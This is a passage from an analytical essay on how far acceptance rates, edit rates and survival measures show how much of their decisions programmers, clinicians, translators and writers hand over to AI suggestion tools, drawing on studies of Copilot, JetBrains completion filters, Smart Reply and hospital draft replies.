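Larger products have more ways to accept a suggestion, and so more rules about what counts. GitHub's dashboard reports an acceptance rate for inline completions. Its data exports also contain a broader count of acceptances, which includes applying a block of code from a chat to a file, inserting it at the cursor, or clicking the Copy button. Clicking Copy counts even if the programmer never pastes the code, but copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not.

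Agents make GitHub's line counts harder to combine. According to GitHub's documentation, the number of lines added includes edits made by agents, but the number of lines suggested does not. Suppose a programmer sees 200 lines of suggested completions and accepts 50, and an agent writes another 400 directly into her files. Dividing lines added by lines suggested gives 225%. An acceptance rate divides acceptances by offers, so it can't account for edits that software makes without offering them first.

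### What the software chooses to show

Suppose a system shows a programmer 100 suggestions and she accepts 20. The company then adds a filter that predicts which suggestions people will ignore, and it hides 33 of the 80 she would have ignored. She accepts the same 20, but now out of 67, so her acceptance rate rises from 20% to about 30%. The same code goes into the file, and she makes the same decision about every suggestion she still sees. If her manager took the acceptance rate to be the system's share of the decisions, he would conclude that the system had gained about 50% more authority.

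JetBrains built filters of this kind using two models. The first, called the trigger, decides whether to request a completion, based on information such as the user's typing speed. The second, called the filter, decides whether to show the finished completion, based on the completion itself. De Moor and colleagues tested each model in live products by comparing users who had it with users who didn't. In the trigger test, both groups already had the filter. The changes below are relative, so an increase of 46.5% would raise an acceptance rate of 20% to about 29%.

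| Test | Users in the two groups | Acceptance rate | Explicit cancellations per completion shown | Ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% (not significant) |
| Filter, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5% (not significant) | −14.0% (not significant) |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0% (not significant) | −13.9% (not significant) |
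| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

The filter raised the acceptance rate by a third to a half, but the share of characters that came from completions did not rise in any of the tests and seems to have fallen. In the three filter tests, the groups were small enough that the fall could be due to chance. In the much larger trigger test, the fall was slight but statistically significant. De Moor and colleagues treat the lower share as a real drawback of filtering, and their tests on past data support this. Together, these results are strong evidence that the acceptance rate can rise without completions supplying more of the code.

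Unlike the filter in the example, a real one sometimes hides completions that the user would have accepted, which is the most likely reason the ratio of completed code fell. JetBrains also applied some fixed rules alongside the filter, such as hiding code that wouldn't compile, so the increase isn't all due to the model. JetBrains set the trigger to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that users changed how they worked with the tool, which created new opportunities for it to offer completions.

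Filters like this are probably common. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier work by researchers affiliated with GitHub, whose filter could hide 25% of suggestions, 95% of which users would have rejected. In a product with Copilot's 27% acceptance rate, that filter would raise the rate to about 34%. For every hundred suggestions generated, it would hide about one that users would have accepted.

Jiang and colleagues built a more accurate replacement for Circuit Breaker, the filter already in use at the company they studied. Their comparison implies that Circuit Breaker predicted correctly only about 38% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. One of the replacement's two most useful inputs was how often the developer had accepted suggestions in the past. A filter that relies on this input will tend to show fewer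 suggestions to people who rarely accept them. If one developer accepts 50 of 100 suggestions and a sceptical colleague accepts 10 of 100, their combined rate is 30%. If the filter hides 50 suggestions that the colleague would have ignored, the combined rate rises to 40%, mainly because the colleague now receives a smaller share of the suggestions.

A company can also raise its acceptance rate by splitting suggestions into smaller pieces. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only if the programmer accepts the first. A programmer who would have accepted 27 of 100 whole suggestions now accepts 54 halves and rejects 73, so her rate rises from 27% to 43% even though the same code ends up in the file. Ziegler and colleagues give this as a reason not to use the acceptance rate as the sole criterion of quality, even though, of the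 measures they tried, it best predicted how productive users felt.

Some changes to the display affect what people can choose. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) found that their new model tended to suggest long, specific answers that users were less likely to pick. They added a bonus for common phrases and tuned its size in live experiments. For the message "Did you manage to print the document?", the model without the bonus suggests "It's printed.", "I have printed it." and "Yes, all done." With the bonus, it suggests two versions of yes and "No, I didn't.", so someone who hadn't printed the document could give a true answer with one tap. When Kannan and colleagues switched off the rules that kept the three suggestions different in the first version of Smart Reply, the click rate on suggestions fell by about 7.5%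 in relative terms.

A higher rate can therefore mean that the system hid suggestions nobody wanted, or that it offered something people had been missing, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Designers also differ in how many unwanted suggestions they are prepared to show. Kannan and colleagues thought it might help to offer replies slightly too often, because an unused suggestion is little trouble to the user. JetBrains holds more back because it worries about distracting programmers in the middle of a thought. With equally good models and equally willing users, JetBrains' approach would produce the higher rate per suggestion shown.

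### Which rates can be compared

The safest comparison is between two versions of one product, tested on similar users at the same time, with the same rules for which suggestions to show. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate for evaluating small changes to the model, but warn that it becomes less valid when the way the product works changes significantly. In JetBrains' tests, for example, the users were comparable and the increases in acceptance were real, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rates would have misjudged how much code the system was writing. It helps to also check a number that doesn't depend on how many suggestions appeared, such as acceptances per hour of work (about six for the Copilot users in 2022) or the ratio of completed code.

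Comparisons between coding products are much looser. Copilot's 27%, Zoominfo's 33% and JetBrains' 31% are similar, and de Moor and colleagues describe their own rate as similar to Copilot's. Programmers seem to have accepted roughly three in ten of the inline completions they saw. The differences between the three figures mean very little, because the rate varies as much within a single product as between products. Copilot's rate was higher for JavaScript and Python than for some other languages. Among all its users in the United States, it was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The 27% figure comes from people who answered a survey, and they accepted slightly more than users in general. An earlier Microsoft tool, IntelliCode Compose, reported only 10% by the same definition. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the kind of completion it offered or perhaps to its interface.

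The two hospital figures, 20% at Stanford and 19.4% at NYU, are similar partly by coincidence. Stanford averaged the rates of individual clinicians, while NYU appears to have pooled all cases. Stanford's pooled rate is 14%, so NYU's staff probably used the drafts more often. The two groups also had different mixes of doctors, nurses and other staff, and NYU improved its model's instructions partway through. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that clinicians everywhere use about a fifth of drafts.

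Published rates are even harder to compare across fields. Copilot's 27% is a share of suggestions and Smart Reply's 12% is a share of replies, so the two figures don't show that programmers defer to software more than people answering email do. Comparing such rates requires recalculating one of them with the other's denominator, which Stanford's counts allow. Its clinicians replied to 12,844 messages, with or without a draft available, and started about 1,400 of those replies from a draft. That is 11% of all replies, close to the 10% and 12% that Google reported. The published 20% would have suggested that clinicians were about twice as willing to use a suggestion as people on their phones.

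A share of all replies is also more useful for judging what the system decided, because rates per suggestion exclude everything people wrote without being shown a suggestion. A tool that makes one suggestion a day, which the user always accepts, has a 100% acceptance rate even though it has written almost nothing. However, the 11% is only the share of Stanford's replies that began with a click on "Start with Draft", and it doesn't measure how much of the draft the clinician kept.

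## Edit rates and what survives of a suggestion

The first of the five premises is that the accepted text remains in the final version. If it doesn't, the acceptance rate can't show what the system decided. Researchers check this by comparing the suggestion with the final text, or by looking for the suggestion again some time later. Both methods give considerably lower rates than the published ones, but they count words, and the number of surviving words can be a poor measure of whether the decision survived.

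### Measuring the difference between two texts

The edit distance between two texts, also known as the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It can count characters or words. Long texts have room for more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide by length. A common version is

edit rate = *d*(*s*, *f*) / max(|*s*|, |*f*|)

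where *s* is the suggestion, *f* is the final text, *d* is the edit distance between them, and |*s*| and |*f*| are their lengths. The rate is 0 if the two texts are identical and 1 if nothing survived.

Word overlap scores ignore the order of the words and count how many appear in both texts. Two of them, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, come from research on automatic summaries and translation. Applied to draft replies, they are roughly

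ROUGE-1 = matching words / words in the draft

BLEU-1 = matching words / words in the sent reply

BLEU-1 also penalizes replies shorter than the draft. If a doctor keeps all 25 words of a draft and adds 25 new ones, BLEU-1 is about 50% and the edit rate is 50%. Only ROUGE-1, at 100%, shows that the whole draft survived.

Retention is the share of accepted text still present after a set time, such as ten minutes or six months. It suits code better than email because code isn't finalized by being sent.

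### One reply edited in two ways

Suppose a patient who takes 10 mg of a blood pressure drug every morning writes that she feels dizzy and asks whether to take less. The system drafts this 25-word reply:

"Hello Maria, thank you for your message. I am sorry you feel dizzy. Take 10 mg each morning until your next appointment. With best wishes."

One doctor changes "10" to "5" and sends it. Another leaves the instruction alone but rewrites everything around it:

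"Hi there. Dizziness is unpleasant, so it was right to get in touch. Take 10 mg each morning until your next appointment. Regards, Dr Lee."

| | Dose changed | Greetings rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Words substituted | 1 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Edit rate | 4% | 64% |
| ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 | 96% | 36% |
| Instruction to the patient | Halve the dose | Same as the draft |

The first doctor overruled the system on the only medical question in the message by halving the dose, while the second kept the suggested 10 mg and politely reworded the reply. Ranking the two replies by edit rate would wrongly suggest that the second doctor overruled the system more. Ziegler and colleagues counted a code completion as "mostly unchanged" if the edit distance was below 33%. By that rule, the first doctor's reply would be mostly unchanged and the second's would not.

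The example is invented, but the problem applies to real claims about oversight. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials nearly always needed to edit AI drafts before sending them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it would be true even if they had only ever changed the greetings. The measures fail here because they weight every word equally, and a score that weights words by how much information they carry might do better.

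### How long accepted code lasts

Ziegler and colleagues tracked accepted Copilot completions because programmers waste time reading and then removing any that turn out to be wrong. They also counted completions with limited changes, because a large block that needs a few corrections can still be useful.

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
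| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Within 30 seconds of accepting AI suggestions, programmers had substantially changed or removed 14% of them. After ten minutes the share was 24%, so more than half of the heavy editing in that period happened in the first half minute. These figures are averages of individual users' rates in early 2022.

The rate can then count surviving completions instead of accepted ones. Of the 504 completions that the average user accepted, 382 were mostly unchanged after ten minutes and 241 were completely unchanged. Counting only the mostly unchanged completions lowers the rate from 27% to 20%, and counting only the completely unchanged ones lowers it to 13%. The 20% figure seems closer to what premise 1 requires, since renaming a variable doesn't undo the system's choice of method, though an edit within the 33% allowance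 could easily reverse a condition.

Ziegler and colleagues were mainly interested in productivity. They matched the logs to 2,047 survey responses, in which users said how much they agreed with 12 statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The acceptance rate correlated at 0.24 with the average answer, the highest of any measure they tried. The share of accepted completions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of almost exactly zero.

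This surprised the researchers, who sensibly explain that a suggestion can be valuable as a template to edit. A programmer who accepts a rough function and rewrites most of it may feel as well served as one who keeps an obvious line. Survival is still relevant, because the number of mostly unchanged completions divided by completions shown had a correlation of 0.22, nearly as high as the acceptance rate's. But knowing what proportion of her accepted code a programmer kept added almost nothing.

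This finding makes it defensible to prefer the plain acceptance rate to more elaborate measures for judging whether people find a tool useful, although a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers. But the finding has no bearing on decision authority, because none of the 12 statements is about who decided what the code does. The template explanation also counts against treating the rate as a measure of that authority, since a programmer who rewrites a template has taken back many of the decisions in it. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, and they don't expect her to be especially productive. She wouldn't have handed over 80% of her decisions either, provided she noticed and cleaned up afterwards.

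GitHub has since given more prominence to how much accepted text survives. *The road to better completions* reports 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but reporting both is an improvement, because users could accept suggestions more often without keeping more of the text.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code for at least five months after agents or people had added them to 215 open-source projects. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's, so Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying nine choices that such studies make, including whether to count lines or whole pull requests and whether renaming a variable counts as a change.

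Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unmodified for longer than human code, and the choices made in the analysis affected the size of the difference much more than its direction. For Devin, which works autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, it found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. Lines in the same project often change together, and after accounting for this, the analysis found the same result in only three of the 22, no more than the researchers got by shuffling the labels.

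Retention over months means little without a baseline for human-written code. If 30% of a tool's code has changed after half a year, the tool may have done badly, or the project may revise 30% of all its code in that time. Time also changes what an edit means. A correction two minutes after pressing Tab probably reflects the programmer's judgment of the suggestion, whereas a change in month five may reflect a new requirement that nobody could have anticipated. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar point about much shorter periods, expecting that accepted text eventually becomes "simply part of the code". Code can also survive for years because nobody has opened the file, so survival alone is weak evidence that anyone approved it.

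### Draft replies in a Dutch hospital

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 16 weeks in 2024, during which 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies. They started 529 of these, or 58%, from the AI draft. The researchers suspected that some clinicians had clicked the wrong button and then cleared the text, so they counted a draft as substantially used only if the BLEU-1 score was at least 0.1, roughly a 10% match. Only 227 replies met this threshold, or 43% of those started from a draft and 25% of all replies.

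| Reply | Number | Median ROUGE-1 | Median BLEU-1 | Median words in draft | Median words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started blank | 390 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 49 | 34 |
| Started from draft, under 10% match | 302 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 50 | 37 |
| Started from draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 53 | 54 |

The middle row is hard to believe, which casts doubt on the drop from 58% to 25%. If that drop were real, premise 1 would fail badly. A 37-word reply containing 58% of the words in a 50-word draft would share 29 words with it and have a BLEU-1 score of about 0.55, even after the penalty for being short. The reported median is 0.01. Medians don't combine this neatly, but that can't explain such a wide gap. The software may have scored matching phrases of up to four words, which is the default in the toolkit the researchers used. In that case, plenty of words from many of the 302 "discarded"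 drafts survived in the replies, and the share of replies that kept something substantial is between 25% and 58%.

The top row provides a baseline. Replies from clinicians who declined the draft and started with an empty box still contained 16% of its words, presumably in large part because polite letters about the same complaint share words such as "you", "the" and "appointment". An overlap of 16% therefore indicates almost no use of the draft, but these clinicians had seen it, so replies from people who hadn't would make a better baseline.

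The study's third measure, "words adjusted", is weaker because it is only the difference in length between the draft and the reply, divided by the length of the draft. A doctor who replaced all 50 words of a draft with 50 others would have adjusted 0%. By this measure, clinicians adjusted 46% of the draft when they ignored it and wrote their own reply.

Accounting for how much of the draft survives can change which group seems to rely on the system more. Gynaecologists started 69% of their replies from the draft, and nephrologists only 44%. But about a quarter of the gynaecologists' draft-based replies passed the 10% threshold, compared with two thirds of the nephrologists'. The draft therefore contributed substantially to 19% of all gynaecology replies and 29% of all nephrology replies. Each of these percentages is based on about 20 messages and on the doubtful BLEU-1 scores, so the reversal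 is only suggestive.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* prints one exchange in translation. A patient recovering from norovirus had to send in a stool sample. The draft said the virus could remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician wrote a longer and much warmer reply, confirmed the three weeks, and advised sending the sample four weeks after the illness. The reply used very little of the draft's wording but still gave its main recommendation, to wait until the virus had cleared, with a longer interval. A low overlap score therefore does not prove that the clinician started afresh, though whether the system deserves any credit depends on what the clinician would have advised without it. The researchers acknowledge that their scores miss synonyms, paraphrase and finer differences in meaning.

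### Share of the words and share of the edits

Comparing two finished texts leaves out everything that happened between them. In *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked 77 students to write an essay on automation in an editor with ChatGPT built in, and logged every keystroke, question and paste. They calculated two ratios from four counts: words the student added (HA), added words the student later deleted (HD), words pasted from ChatGPT (GP), and pasted words the student deleted (GD).

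student's share of the words = (HA − HD) / [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)]

student's share of the edits = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

The first ratio describes the finished essay, and subtracting it from 1 gives the system's share of the output. Deleting ChatGPT's words counts as a contribution by the student in the second ratio, which describes the work of writing the essay. Jelson and colleagues grouped the students by both ratios.

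| Group | Students | Average share of the words | Average share of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The ratios are similar for three of the groups but differ sharply for the Drafters. These students typically wrote a draft, asked ChatGPT to rewrite it and pasted the result over the original. If a student types 300 words, deletes them and pastes a 300-word revision, the student's share is 0 of the words but 600/900, or 0.67, of the edits. If ChatGPT only polished the prose, the student chose the argument and the order of the points, so a system share of 100% of the words is badly misleading.

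ChatGPT sometimes contributed ideas as well as polish. One of the Drafters wrote three paragraphs unaided and asked ChatGPT to elaborate. It proposed an additional idea, and the student asked to see it written out, then replaced the original draft with the result. Neither ratio distinguishes this essay from one whose ideas were all the student's.

One student in the study's Collaborators group had ChatGPT write the first draft and made small changes to suit their own style. The student kept the perspective on automation that ChatGPT had picked from the three in the assignment. That was arguably the biggest decision in the essay, though the student may have agreed with that perspective. Two Lead Authors scored close to 1 on both measures without working independently. One took ideas from ChatGPT's answer to the assignment and then wrote alone, and the other asked for a complete essay and used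 it as reference material.

Jelson and colleagues acknowledge that the share of the words can fail to reflect who supplied the ideas and structure, and that the share of the edits doesn't measure the effort of planning, understanding ChatGPT's answers or deciding whether to use them. They consider tracing where an idea came from an open problem. Another weakness of the second ratio is that a student can raise their share of the edits without changing the essay, by typing a sentence, deleting it and typing it again. The sample is also small, the essays were ungraded and the model was GPT-3.5, so the sizes of the groups may not hold elsewhere. The ratios disagree because of their formulas, so the disagreement would appear with any model.

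### What editing leaves behind in translations

Professional translators were correcting machine output long before doctors were. *Time Is Effort* (2025) explains that research on this work, known as post-editing, separates three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is how long the editing takes, technical effort is the number of edits or keystrokes, and cognitive effort is how hard the translator thinks. The standard edit rate in this field is HTER, which *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) describes as the minimum number of edits needed to turn the machine's version into the corrected one. Researchers have estimated cognitive effort from pauses in typing and how long the translator's eyes rest on the text.

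A translator's HTER for a sentence is zero if they type three other wordings and then restore the machine's, if they think hard about the sentence and decide it is right, or if they never read it. HTER therefore can't show whether the translator kept real authority over the sentence or left it to the machine. *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites earlier work that found HTER limited as a measure of mental effort and suggested editing time instead, though interruptions can distort editing time.

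Keystroke counts mostly measure how much labour the machine saved. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators pressed 1.33 keys per source character when working from scratch and 0.54 when correcting machine output, a reduction of 59%. The share of keystrokes that produced text fell from 77% to 46%, and most of the rest were for moving around and deleting. The translators handed over most of the typing, but that doesn't show they handed over decisions, since someone who dictates to a secretary also hands over the typing.

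A low edit rate also doesn't show that a machine was involved. In an experiment in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters corrected human and machine translations without knowing which was which. From German into English, they changed only 37 of 150 machine-translated segments and even fewer of the human-translated ones. People leave good text alone whether a person or a machine wrote it. If doctors at a hospital barely edit the drafts, the doctors might be careless or the drafts might be excellent.

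When translators edit machine output, some of the machine's wording tends to remain. Toral's *Post-editese* (2019) compared corrected machine translations with translations people had written from scratch. One of its measures was lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In all six comparisons, the corrected translations were less varied than the human ones, by 1.2% to 4.8%, but more varied than the raw machine output, which was 2.9% to 10.9% below the human level. Toral's explanation is that the machine's wording primes translators to settle for something close to it.

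There are reasons to be cautious about Toral's results. In two of his three datasets, the translators did only light editing, and in one of those they were told to change as little as possible. The human translators in one dataset may have been amateurs, and those in another worked from a different source language. Toral also cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a classifier using 55 features could identify the corrected texts. The traces are probably real but small, and readers may not notice them.

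Writers may not notice how much of a model's style survives their edits. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people work on texts where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. For some tasks, they wrote alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft from a language model and edited it until it sounded like them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own writing, as measured by software that scores similarity of style, but the results were still closer to the model's style. Participants still rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone.

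Baumler and colleagues leave open whether the participants missed what the software detected or the software detected things the participants don't care about. They also compared each person's writing across different tasks, which could exaggerate the distance. Even so, someone can edit a text until it feels like their own while many small pieces of the model's phrasing remain. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the result shows that the model influenced the wording of the vows but doesn't show that it determined what they promised.

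### What an edit rate can correct

The most reliable correction is to exclude acceptances where none of the suggestion was kept, such as suggestions that Ansible Lightspeed's users accepted and then deleted, or a doctor's click on the wrong button. This requires only a record of deletions and can lower an acceptance rate substantially.

Partial edits are harder to measure. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the fraction of text that survived gives a reasonable estimate of how much of the suggested wording people used. With 60% acceptance and 70% survival, that is 42%. But it doesn't estimate how many of the suggested decisions they adopted. In the case of the dizzy patient, 96% of the reply would count as used, even though the doctor had reversed its instruction.

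A better method is to have someone read a sample. The reader lists the decisions in each draft (the dose, whether the patient needs to come in, when to send the sample) and marks which are still in the reply. The two versions of the blood pressure message would then score 0 and 1, which ranks them correctly. This is slow, and readers will sometimes disagree about what counts as a decision. But a random sample of 100 drafts with one main decision each would estimate the share of decisions that survived to within about 10 percentage points, and hospitals already store both texts. Tai-Seale and colleagues printed comparisons of drafts and replies that can be read this way, and in both of the cases described earlier, the physician had changed the medical advice.

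Even this careful count can't show whether a doctor who kept the 10 mg would have chosen it without seeing the draft.

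## Whether the person would have written the same thing anyway

The doctor who left the dizzy patient's dose at 10 mg may have meant to write 10 mg anyway, in which case the draft only saved her typing. If she had been about to halve the dose, the draft changed the patient's treatment. Premise 2 assumes that every accepted suggestion differs from what the person would have written, so testing it requires estimating how often that is true.

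### From acceptance to displacement

Let *A* be the acceptance rate and *c* the match rate, which is the fraction of suggestions that agree with what the person would have written unassisted. Let *s* be the chance that the person accepts a suggestion that differs from it. If people accept every match, then

*A* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

The first term covers acceptances that changed nothing. The second is displacement, which equals the acceptance rate minus the match rate, *A* − *c*.

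Programmers accept roughly 30% of inline completions, according to their logs. If 20% of all suggestions match what the programmer was going to type anyway, and the programmer accepts all of those, then only 10 of every 100 suggestions displaced something the programmer would have written. If 5% match, then 25 of every 100 did.

| Match rate (*c*) | Accepted matches per 100 suggestions | Displacements per 100 suggestions | Chance of accepting a suggestion that differs (*s*) | Share of acceptances that displaced something |
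|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30% | 100% |
| 5% | 5 | 25 | 26% | 83% |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In practice, people don't accept every match. Some of the students in Hutchison and colleagues' Java study typed suggestions out character by character, and a fast typist may finish the line before noticing the grey text. If people accept only a share *m* of the matches, the formula becomes

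*A* = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*s*

If people accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, 20 of the 100 match what they would have written, and they accept three quarters of those matches, then 15 of the 30 acceptances are matches and the other 15 displaced something. If they accept only half of the matches, displacement rises to 20. Subtracting the match rate *c* from the acceptance rate *A* gives the least possible displacement, which occurs when people accept every match. The most is *A* itself, which occurs when they accept none. At 30% acceptance, a match rate of 20% puts displacement between 10% and 30% of suggestions, a range too wide to be much help. A match rate of 5% puts it between 25% and 30%, which is narrow enough for a close estimate.

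### Experiments that ask for the person's own answer first

Researchers who study advice have an easy way to find out what people would have done without it. They ask. The participant gives an answer, sees the adviser's answer and then gives a final one. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. In the Dutch hospital's norovirus case, the draft advised waiting three weeks before sending a stool sample, and the clinician told the patient to wait four. If the clinician had planned to say six weeks, the weight of advice was (4 − 6) / (3 − 6), or 0.67, meaning the draft moved the answer two thirds of the way from six weeks to three. If the clinician had already planned to say four weeks, it was 0. Nobody can calculate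 the actual value because the record doesn't show what the clinician planned to say before seeing the draft.

Most suggestions aren't numbers. For choices between options, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two fractions:

agreement fraction = final decisions that agree with the system / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions the person changed to agree with the system / decisions where they disagreed at first

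The switch fraction is the *s* in the formula above. The agreement fraction is *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*, provided that nobody abandons an answer that already matches the AI's. If someone agrees with an AI on 70 of 100 questions from the start, and its suggestions change their answers to match on 6 of the other 30, the agreement fraction is 76% and the switch fraction is 20%.

Like the agreement fraction, an acceptance rate counts both people who were persuaded and people who already agreed. For a similar reason, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure of trust. Participants in *Why not both?* (2023) rated how much they had relied on the model. In 29% of the trials where they agreed with it, they gave a score below 3 out of 7, so they had mostly followed their own judgment.

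*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. When the two match, reliance is undefined, because following the AI and ignoring it lead to the same choice.

Guo and colleagues then separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Someone who follows the AI on exactly those 60 gets every question right. Someone who follows it on 60 questions chosen at random gets 52 right on average, 36 by following and 16 by not following. Both have a reliance of 60%. Guo and colleagues call the second person's shortfall "discrimination loss". In their reanalysis of an experiment with law-school admission questions,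 participants followed the AI slightly too often, but discrimination loss accounted for most of the performance they lost. So even a correct value of *s* shows only how often people accepted the system's answer over their own, not whether they had good reason to.

The value of *s* varies too much between people and over time for a typical figure from these experiments to apply to Copilot or a hospital inbox. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, found an overall switch rate of about 21%. When participants had no information about the AI's quality, the rates were 22%, 24% and 25% for a poor, a middling and a good AI, which are statistically indistinguishable. Participants who were told the AI's quality switched more for the good AI than for the other two. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between how much users trusted an AI at a given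 moment and how often they switched to its answer.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is also impractical outside a laboratory, because a programmer who has written her own line no longer needs the completion. People who have committed to an answer might also defend it. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy. This is mildly reassuring, though two groups can be equally accurate while following the AI at different rates.

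### The match rate changes within a session

The match rate may vary even for one person using one tool. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use Copilot on tasks of 20 to 40 minutes and asked them to talk through their work. The programmers switched between two ways of working, which the paper calls acceleration and exploration.

In acceleration, the programmer knows what comes next and uses Copilot to get there faster. One participant typed `client_conn.se` and immediately accepted `client_conn.send_message()`. Another said, "I already have the line of code in mind", and just wanted to see whether Copilot could type it faster. People working this way quickly checked a suggestion for the function names and structure they expected, and mostly rejected it if these were missing. One immediately rejected a loop because he wanted a recursive solution,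 in which a function calls itself.

In exploration, the programmer isn't sure how to proceed. Participants described what they wanted in a comment, opened a panel with up to ten suggestions, and read them much more carefully. They were also more willing to accept code that wasn't quite right. One accepted a 40-line block because it was "close enough to what I want that I can modify it".

In the formula, acceleration has a high *c* and a low *s*, while exploration has a low *c* and a high *s*. Barke and colleagues didn't count matches, so the figures below are invented to illustrate how this pattern can affect a log.

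| | Acceleration | Exploration | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Matches, all accepted | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Different suggestions accepted | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Displacement | 10% | 28% | 19% |

The programmer accepts twice as many suggestions when she knows what she is doing, but the system changes nearly three times as much of her code when she doesn't. A manager who treated the acceptance rate as the system's share of the decisions would wrongly conclude that the system decided more in the half of the session where she knew what she was doing.

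How a session divides between exploration and acceleration depends on the person and the task. The 20 participants spent a total of 248.6 minutes in exploration and 104.7 in acceleration, but some of the tasks deliberately required unfamiliar software libraries. Participants who used the programming language professionally spent more of their time in acceleration. One who worked out the algorithm for his task early spent 15.8 minutes in acceleration and 3.4 in exploration. A match rate measured on experts doing routine work would be badly wrong for beginners, and for the same experts on a new project.

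The division isn't always clear either, because a suggestion can fit a programmer's plan and still change the code. One programmer saw Copilot add a check that two users of a chat program were different people, and said he probably wouldn't have remembered it on a first attempt.

During exploration, a suggestion may also displace code that the programmer would have taken from someone else. "What would have been a StackOverflow search, Copilot pretty much gave that to me", one participant said, referring to a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Without Copilot, he might have copied a stranger's answer. The suggestion may then have changed the code a good deal without taking any decision away from him, since he would have left that choice to somebody else anyway. The formula correctly counts this as displacement, even though the displaced text would not really have been his.

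### How to estimate a match rate

The most direct method is to hide some suggestions at random. The system still generates every suggestion, but in, say, one case out of 50 it hides the suggestion and records what the person writes. The match rate is the fraction of hidden suggestions that agree with the person's text. Because the hidden cases are chosen at random, they cover the same users and the same mix of work as the rest of the log.

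Random withholding also accounts for matches that people type by hand, as long as the comparison uses the finished text rather than Tab presses. Suppose the final text matches the suggestion in 35% of cases where people saw it, because they accepted 30% and typed another 5% themselves. Where the suggestion was hidden, the text matches in 20% of cases. Displacement is the difference, 15 percentage points. The formula gives the same result if people accept three quarters of the matches, but the comparison doesn't require knowing that share in advance. It does assume that seeing a suggestion never makes someone abandon the words they had planned.

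Hiding a suggestion to see what a programmer writes without it has other weaknesses. A programmer who is used to grey suggestion text may pause and wait for it, then write something hastier than usual. She may also still be influenced by suggestions she accepted five lines earlier. These problems are tolerable for short completions. In a hospital, where a doctor might see one draft per message, earlier suggestions have less influence within a task, but there are far fewer cases to learn from.

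Comparing people who chose a suggestion with those who declined it is no substitute for random assignment. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* describes a study at Columbia University's medical centre, where using the AI drafts was associated with a 29.5% reduction in patients' wait for a reply. But overall response times rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced the tool. The most likely explanation for at least part of the gap is that staff used the drafts on messages that were quick to answer. The same kind of selection would bias match rates. Doctors who read a draft and then start from a blank reply often do so because the draft was far from what they wanted, so their replies would make the match rate look too low.

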